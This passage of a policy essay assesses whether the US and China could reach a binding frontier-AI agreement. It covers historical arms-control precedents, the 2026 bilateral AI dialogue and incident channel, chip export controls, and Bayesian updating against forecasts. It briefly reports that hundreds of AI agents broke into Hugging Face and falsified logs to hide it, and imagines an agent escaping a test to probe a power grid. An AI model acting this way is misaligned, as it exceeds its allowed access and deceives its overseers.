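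The return was quick partly because each country sets its own target under the agreement and no one can penalise a country that misses it. If one president accepts an agreement alone, the next can leave it the same way, and other governments have now seen this happen twice. Another return may be harder because the administration announced in January 2026 that it would also leave the underlying climate convention, which a country must belong to before it can join the Paris agreement. The Senate approved that convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin it without a new vote.

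### From the Baruch Plan to the test ban

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

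The two governments never came back to it. On 5 August 1963, seventeen years later, they and Britain signed a far smaller treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. The treaty covered only tests that each side could check from outside, since instruments abroad could pick up an explosion in the air.

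Changes of leadership mattered here, but slowly. Dwight Eisenhower succeeded Harry Truman in January 1953 and Joseph Stalin died that March, so both governments had new leaders within seven years of Baruch's speech. The treaty took another ten years, and Eisenhower left office after two full terms without one. Between the speech and the treaty, the American arsenal grew from about ten weapons to more than 25,000.

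This history partly supports both skeptics and optimists. A skeptic in 1946 would have been right that the great powers would never accept international control of nuclear energy on Baruch's terms, but wrong to conclude that they would never agree on anything binding, which they did in 1963. If AI follows the same path, the first real limit will be narrow, will cover only what governments can check without trusting one another, and will come after the build-up it might have prevented. UK AISI's scientists are worried about a process that is already under way, so for them a seventeen-year delay would be little better than failure.

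### What the midterm elections can change

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, but not for president. Whichever party controls each chamber when the new Congress meets in January, Trump will still decide whether the United States signs a G20 text, how it votes at the UN and what its diplomats offer China.

Congress can't negotiate for Trump or make him sign anything. It can't easily prepare for a treaty either, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and an election for a third of the seats almost never gives one party that majority. The midterms therefore don't test the political-cycle reading in foreign policy. Foreign governments may still study the results for clues about who will win in 2028, and may hold back offers they would rather make to Trump's successor.

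Congress has more power over what happens inside the United States. A majority in either chamber controls that chamber's committees, which can summon officials and ask why the American testing centre stopped publishing its assessments. Together, the two chambers could establish the centre in law, increase its budget and require it to publish. Without a treaty, they could also require American developers to report incidents and admit independent evaluators, much as Burnham proposes. Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

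Legislators sometimes avoid a veto by attaching a measure to a spending bill the president wants. In 1992 Congress did this with a nine-month halt to nuclear testing, which George H. W. Bush opposed but signed into law. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since. Formal negotiations on a complete test ban began in Geneva in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature two years later, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

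## Whether visible danger brings rivals to the table

In 2026, Donald Trump's administration began talking to China about the dangers of AI. He was president all year, so a change of government can't explain why the talks began. One possible cause is fear, first of a powerful new model and then of AI agents that broke into outside systems. Another possible cause is trade, since the two governments were already meeting about tariffs and could add AI to the agenda with little effort.

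### The talks of 2024

The American and Chinese governments recognised the need for formal talks on AI in November 2023 and held the first in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

The American and Chinese delegations came to Geneva for different reasons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

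Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it had not seemed interested.

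These contacts took place two years before the break-ins of summer 2026, so rivals can evidently start talking without such a scare. They also provide a baseline for the 2026 talks, which would be poor evidence that danger had changed anyone's mind if they had only repeated Geneva and Lima.

### Beijing in May

Sullivan's remark comes from *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from the week of Trump's visit to Beijing. He added that the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks". Officials told the newspaper that the two sides had quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel because of alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a new Anthropic model feared for its skill at cyberattacks.

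After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI, but the White House had not confirmed the agreement when the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC covered the announcement on its news page.

By 22 July, Reuters had learned from several sources that the first meeting would be in September and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The White House and the Treasury did not comment, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected little from a first meeting beyond agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The results the two governments published in September do not define a frontier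 model.

### New York and Washington in September

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. He told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, Associated Press, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The next day he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up an "incident line". Bessent also wanted to discuss protocols so that both governments could agree on which dangers mattered most.

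Chinese officials gave the subject much less attention. Despite its title, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade and has one sentence on AI. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

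The clearest written record is a White House fact sheet from 25 September, the last day of Xi's state visit to Washington, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the two countries had established a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed all three points the next day. Because both governments put the same results in writing, the September agreement is firmer than anything they have reported since.

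The accounts differ on one point. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua did not mention this and kept using "AI".

Neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes this gap in the American text. The experts VOA interviewed disagreed about where to set the threshold. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

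In July, in the best-known incident of the summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI tools, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Washington would probably have had to tell Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's. Australia, whose government portal an OpenAI agent also breached, is not part of the arrangement.

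Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would cover deliberate attacks with AI as well as accidents. Governments will find deliberate attacks harder to discuss than accidents, because one of those governments may be responsible.

The governments would also need information to share through a channel. Triolo said that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The American guidance of October 2026 only asks developers to report them, so Washington could warn Beijing only about incidents that companies chose to disclose or that officials discovered themselves.

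Both governments distinguished the dialogue from global governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had rejected global governance at the UN, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". When a reporter in Beijing asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and described talks with Washington as part of a stable relationship between the two countries (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China had taken much the same view of the Geneva talks. Beijing can therefore pursue both bilateral talks and global governance through the UN, while the Trump administration accepts the talks on condition that they never turn into global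 governance.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest description so far of the dialogue's purpose. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command.

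The exchange on testing would be new and valuable, but it was only something an American official expected from a future meeting. Neither government mentioned testing in its written account of the September agreement. Bessent himself warned that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the APEC summit where Trump attacked "globalist regulation". In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua attributes this only to Xi. The only agreement it reports is an action plan for the two countries' relationship in general. It doesn't mention the dialogue, the incident channel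 or the military use of AI. The White House had not yet published its own account when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

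Bessent also described the agreement in several ways during the same interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI was not to be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" was to begin without a human. The last version would let a general order an attack and leave machines to choose every target, which the first would forbid. Bessent also did not explain whether being "involved" means approving each strike or only supervising.

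Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that armies need clear rules on which decisions humans must make. Without them, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also pointed out that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents, and an army with that aim has a reason to interpret a vague rule loosely. The 2024 Lima understanding covered far less, but it clearly identified a decision that humans must control, the use of nuclear weapons.

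It is unconfirmed whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent said in September that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, later reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November and were preparing for it within their trade consultations. That is evidence only of a plan, but a short session would be easy to miss, since Xinhua gave the September one a single sentence.

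### How far up the scale

The table places the results of 2026 on the four-grade scale of coordination.

| Result | Who has confirmed it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing | Shared language |
| An exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, as an expectation | Shared science and testing, if it happens |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing, as something they will set up | Incident communication, on paper |
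| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Shared language |

The incident channel, through which the United States and China agreed to warn each other of accidents, is the only clear advance on 2024. They agreed to it without any known joint test of a model, which shows that states can skip that step. But neither government has announced that the channel is working, and the public already could not see CAISI's assessments when Washington agreed to the channel.

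The military understanding has no text and no means of verification, so although it sounds like a limit, it falls short of the highest grade, binding limits with verification. Verification would be very hard, because a foreign government can see that a missile has hit a building but usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

### Alarm and trade as causes

Trade diplomacy alone doesn't explain the timing. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in their tariff war in October 2025, but the Washington Examiner describes the meeting planned for September 2026 as the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Officials had been meeting about trade for months without an AI dialogue. The most obvious change in the spring of 2026 was the arrival of Mythos, and officials at the time gave it as the reason. They may have preferred that explanation to admitting they had neglected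 Biden's channel, but Sullivan, who had no reason to flatter them, also noticed a sudden change.

The summer's incidents came too late to have started the talks. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, two months after Beijing had announced the dialogue. The idea of an emergency channel also predates the attack. But the incidents probably changed the agenda. When Bessent listed the leading dangers on 21 September, in an interview reported in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he began with "uncontrollable agents" and also discussed the Hugging Face attack. German public radio made the same connection in Deutschlandfunk's *USA und China sprechen über Informationsaustausch bei KI-Entwicklung* (2026), which mentions the talks alongside recent cases of agents entering real companies' systems.

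The AI companies' calls to slow down had the least visible effect. In July their employees signed the letter on pacing automated AI research. On 12 September, eight days before the New York talks, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) then urged the two governments to take up the question that month.

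Neither government mentioned the pace of development when it announced the September results, and Trump was still resisting a slowdown. Bessent wanted to hold the companies responsible for their agents' actions. He told CNBC that the companies "can slow down anytime they want to", which ignores the race between them.

Alarm seems to have put AI on the agenda, but existing trade talks provided the setting. The AI dialogue has no organisation of its own. A treasury secretary and a vice premier lead it as part of their economic consultations, and the White House's fact sheet lists the AI agreements after tariffs and coal exports. Without those regular meetings, officials worried about Mythos would have had to set up a new channel, in a relationship where almost every new contact is politically sensitive.

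On this account, visible danger did move a government that had shown no interest in such talks, but the danger that first moved it was a capable model rather than an accident. The later accidents led to no mutual limits on AI, as skeptics would have predicted.

### Chip controls before the summit

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies could get around the existing controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Head Topics reported that it took effect on the day the presidents met.

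China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule went against understandings between the two leaders (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Legal sales were also shrinking. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products to China, including the H200, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*). Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chips.

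The controls worsen relations, and they also make a future limit on computing power harder to negotiate, because Washington would be asking China to accept a ceiling on something Washington is already trying to withhold. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An official who believes this will see any agreement that narrows the lead as a danger in itself.

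Even the incident channel could suffer, because a Chinese laboratory that reported an accident in detail might reveal that it had been using chips it was not supposed to have. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

But the dispute did not stop the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes Trump and Xi holding hands and briefly hugging. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account. Trump suggested to Fox News that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The talks have so far continued despite a serious quarrel over technology, though neither side has yet had to give up anything for them.

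### How much further the talks could go

China has not offered to slow down either. In their public statements on the dialogue, Chinese officials have asked for cooperation and human control, both of which a developer can support while building ever more capable models as fast as it likes. Trump gives China as his reason for refusing to slow down, and Beijing has not tested that excuse by proposing that both countries slow down.

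A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic", according to a summary of her views in the newsletter AI Safety China. She recommended work on narrow problems where both countries clearly share the risk. Her examples included technical exchanges on testing, exercises for officials to rehearse an AI emergency, a common vocabulary, and a way to communicate about incidents.

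She also warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This is probably the best argument for the channel, and it holds even if the two countries never trust each other. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and started probing a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would see what looked like an attack from the United States and might retaliate within hours. A credible warning could prevent that, which would serve Washington's interests as much as Beijing's. This argument doesn't extend to limits on frontier AI, because a government can want both to avoid an accidental war and to win the AI race.

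This is consistent with Chris McGuire's judgement that the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship can support. The other experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting also had modest expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was more hopeful in September and told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow.

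The dialogue also depends on other parts of the relationship. The tariff truce, extended by two months, expires on 10 January 2027. On 25 November, China's foreign ministry objected to reports that Washington planned new tariffs (Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to discuss the truce in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could end along with the consultations in which they take place, unless both governments value the talks enough to move them elsewhere.

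The Geneva channel ended with a change of president, and the current channel relies heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Republican losses in the midterm elections had not altered Trump's basic approach to China (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

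## How far these events should change an estimate

The retreat of 2025 makes a binding agreement on AI look less likely, and the American-Chinese talks of 2026 make one look more likely. People who accept both statements can still disagree widely about how likely an agreement is. Simple arithmetic shows where they disagree, but not which numbers are right.

The estimate is of how likely it is that a binding agreement on frontier AI that includes the United States and China is attainable within ten years. "Attainable" means that both governments would accept some such agreement if negotiators worked for it, not that they will sign one. The likelihood also depends on the terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose demanding ones, under which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous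 research. A legal duty to report serious accidents would also be binding, but far easier to accept.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after learning something new. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30 per cent means three chances in favour for every seven against, so the odds are 3 to 7. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

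The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent probability that an agreement is attainable. They think the 2025 retreat had a probability of 0.9 if the structural reading is right and no agreement is attainable, and 0.6 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.9, or two-thirds, so odds of 3 to 7 become 2 to 7, or about 22 per cent.

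How far the estimate moves depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. In 2024 hardly anyone would have given a probability of 0.9 to the two countries refusing the same declaration, under any theory, but 0.09 and 0.06 would produce the same 22 per cent as 0.9 and 0.6.

Suppose the same person thinks the events of 2026, taken together, were twice as likely if an agreement is attainable as if it is not. The odds double from 2:7 to 4:7, and the estimate rises to about 36 per cent. With these numbers, someone who considers both years should end slightly more hopeful than they began.

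### One administration, three events

The 22 per cent figure comes from treating the retreat as one event. Someone could instead count refusing to sign in Paris, taking "safety" out of the institute's name, and rejecting global governance at the UN as three separate American actions. If each has a ratio of two-thirds, multiplying by all three would lower the odds to 8 to 63, or about 11 per cent.

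The three actions should not count as independent pieces of evidence, because a single administration took all three and knowing about one helped predict the others. Anyone who heard JD Vance speak in Paris could have guessed that the US AI Safety Institute might be renamed, whether or not a treaty was attainable in the long run.

The better method is to ask how surprising each event was to someone who already knew about the earlier ones. Suppose that, after the Paris refusal, the renaming and the rejection at the UN each had a probability, given the events before it, of 0.9 if no agreement is attainable and 0.85 if one is. Together they then lower the estimated probability that an agreement is attainable only from 22 per cent to about 20. The rejection at the UN may deserve a little more weight, because the United States had joined the consensus on the UN's AI bodies a month earlier.

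Britain's refusal raises the same problem if London was following Washington.

Optimists can also make the mistake of counting related events as independent evidence. The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, held it in September, and discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. These were stages of one process. Someone who treated them as three independent events, each twice as probable if an agreement is attainable as if it is not, would wrongly raise the probability that an agreement is attainable from 22 per cent to about 70 per cent.

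### A skeptic's inputs

A skeptic could accept the method and the starting figure and still reach a very different estimate. Suppose they give the retreat a probability of 0.95 if no agreement is attainable and 0.3 if one is. Suppose they also think rivals would set up a dialogue and an incident channel in almost any case, so they give the events of 2026 a probability of 0.9 if an agreement is attainable and 0.8 if not, a ratio of 1.125.

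| | First set of inputs | Skeptic's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 30% | 30% |
| Probability of the 2025 retreat if no agreement is attainable | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the 2025 retreat if one is attainable | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Estimate after 2025 | 22% | 12% |
| Likelihood ratio for the events of 2026 | 2 | 1.125 |
| Estimate after 2026 | 36% | 13% |

Changing one number at a time from the 36 per cent estimate shows which input drives the gap. Raising 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the estimate only to 35 per cent. Cutting the 2026 ratio from 2 to 1.125 lowers it to 24 per cent. Cutting 0.6 to 0.3 has the largest effect, lowering it to 22 per cent. The main disagreement is therefore about how likely the retreat was in a world where a treaty is within reach.

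The case for 0.6 is that the retreat had many temporary causes, such as a new administration and a host with other priorities, and that two more American presidential terms will begin within the ten years. The case for 0.3 is that a treaty within ten years would need early groundwork, and Washington moved further from laying it as 2025 went on. A figure nearer 0.6 seems more reasonable for the Paris refusal alone, but the skeptic's argument is stronger for the year as a whole.

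The table's starting estimate of 30 per cent is also higher than most skeptics would choose. Someone who starts at 10 per cent and uses the first, more hopeful set of inputs ends at about 13 per cent, as the skeptic in the table does. Two people can therefore agree on what every event of 2025 and 2026 meant and still reach different estimates because they held different ones in 2024.

*Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, illustrates what a skeptical starting estimate can rest on. The writer had long doubted that governments would create any global governance regime, and gives five reasons: experience with social media regulation, the economic rewards of AI, polarisation in Washington, the Trump administration's inability to manage a major governance effort, and rivalry with China. Only the reason about the administration would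 clearly cease to apply once it left office. The writer still thought prediction markets might be pointing to a slowdown. A slowdown would not require a treaty, since one government or a few companies can slow down by themselves.

### Hindsight, selection and the distance to a treaty

The 0.9 in the example may be too high, because it is easy to give a high probability to something that has already happened. A skeptic who would have expected in 2024 that the United States and Britain would keep signing can't now claim that skepticism made the refusals likely. If the refusals were equally probable whether or not skepticism is correct, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30 per cent.

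People also choose which events to count after they know how things turned out. The Paris refusal became famous because it was dramatic. But the United States also joined the UN consensus that August, and it was still a member of the safety institutes' network when the network changed its name in December. If those two facts together were 1.4 times as probable if an agreement is attainable as if it is not, they would raise the estimate from 22 per cent back to about 29. A count of 2026 likewise has to include the American vote against the UN's scientific panel and the new chip controls along with the talks. The ratio of 2 applies to the whole year, so anyone who based it only on the talks has set it too high.

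The test's biggest weakness is that refusing to sign a declaration is different from refusing a treaty. A government that dislikes a paragraph on the environment may refuse to sign whether or not it would accept limits on frontier AI. The more such reasons explain the refusal, the closer the ratio comes to 1. Using probabilities of 0.85 and 0.8 to represent the wrong-measure reading, instead of 0.9 and 0.6, the retreat lowers the estimate by only about one point.

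The 2026 talks are also some distance from a treaty. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings that July, wanted the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without an arms-control-style deal or negotiations over export controls. If officials follow this advice, the dialogue could succeed completely without bringing binding limits any closer. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* is more hopeful, suggesting that ending a two-year freeze on direct engagement could lead to more substantive breakthroughs. A ratio of 2 makes sense for someone who expects that progression, and 1.125 for someone who doesn't.

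A strong test would be an event that is much more probable on one view than on the other. Suppose the probability that the two governments let each other inspect a large AI data centre is 0.2 if an agreement is attainable and 0.01 if not. The ratio is 20, so if the inspections took place, the 36 per cent estimate would rise to about 92 per cent and the skeptic's 13 per cent to about 75. Both changes are larger than those justified by everything that happened in 2025 and 2026.

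### What forecasters expected

Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts, has several questions about international AI agreements. The closest to the claim estimated here is *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed*, which covers a treaty signed by both the United States and China. A similar question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), requires both countries to join the treaty, not just sign it. *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established* requires at least three G7 countries to take part but does not require China to. The table gives the forecasts with their dates.

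| Question | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, signed by both | 22 January 2025 | 35% before 2030, 59% before 2035, 71% before 2040 |
| The same | Later in 2025 | 26%, 40% and 50% |
| Both "party to" such a treaty | 4 July 2025 | 19% for 2030, 30% for 2035 |
| The same | Later in 2025 | 16% and 25% |
| New AI safety organisation with three G7 members before 2029 | Autumn 2025 | 46% |
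| The same | 19 July 2026 | 35% |
| American-Chinese agreement "to limit frontier AI development" before 2029 | 4 June 2026 | 9% |
| American-Chinese "AGI-limiting treaty" signed before 2030 | 5 June 2026 | 5% |

The forecast for signing a treaty moved most. In *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus collection, the chance of a treaty before 2035 fell from 59 per cent just before the Paris summit to 40 per cent later that year. In odds, this is a likelihood ratio of about 0.46, between the two-thirds in the first set of inputs and the skeptic's 0.32. The group was too small and changeable for this to be a useful independent check. It had 19 people in January and 26 by the later date, so newcomers could account for much of the change. Forecasters may also have been reacting to Trump's presidency in general, since he had taken office only two days before the January reading.

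The approaching deadline can explain most of the fall in the forecast for a new organisation, from 46 per cent in autumn 2025 to 35 per cent in July 2026. The earlier figure appears in *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00%* (2025), a side question about the forecast itself. When a question has a fixed deadline, the forecast should drop as time runs out, even if nothing happens. If the chance had been spread evenly over the remaining months, 46 per cent would have shrunk to a little under 40 per cent by July 2026.

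The June 2026 Metaculus forecasts on an agreement to limit frontier AI and on an AGI-limiting treaty come from larger groups, of 144 and 110 forecasters, and are far below the 2025 treaty forecasts. A treaty that only monitored AI development would satisfy the 2025 questions but neither of the later ones, so the gap is better evidence that wording matters than that forecasters lost hope between the two dates. An estimate for a treaty that imposes real limits should probably start well below 30 per cent.

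Other forecasts are hard to reconcile with these. In December 2024, *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) stood at 50 per cent for an agency overseeing the most transformative AI before 2030, a high figure given that only five years remained. In October 2025, forecasters on *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gave only 5 per cent for a signature before 2031. They were judging a specific treaty idea that Washington was known to dislike, while forecasters asked about "any AI regulation treaty" could imagine a mild one.

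None of these forecasts is good enough to replace the illustrative inputs. The treaty questions whose forecasts moved in 2025 had fewer than thirty forecasters, and the larger groups answered questions with different wording. No expert survey seems to have included the same question about an American-Chinese treaty both before and after Paris. The most recent figure is from July 2026, so it can't show whether the September talks or Andy Burnham's proposed compact changed forecasters' minds.
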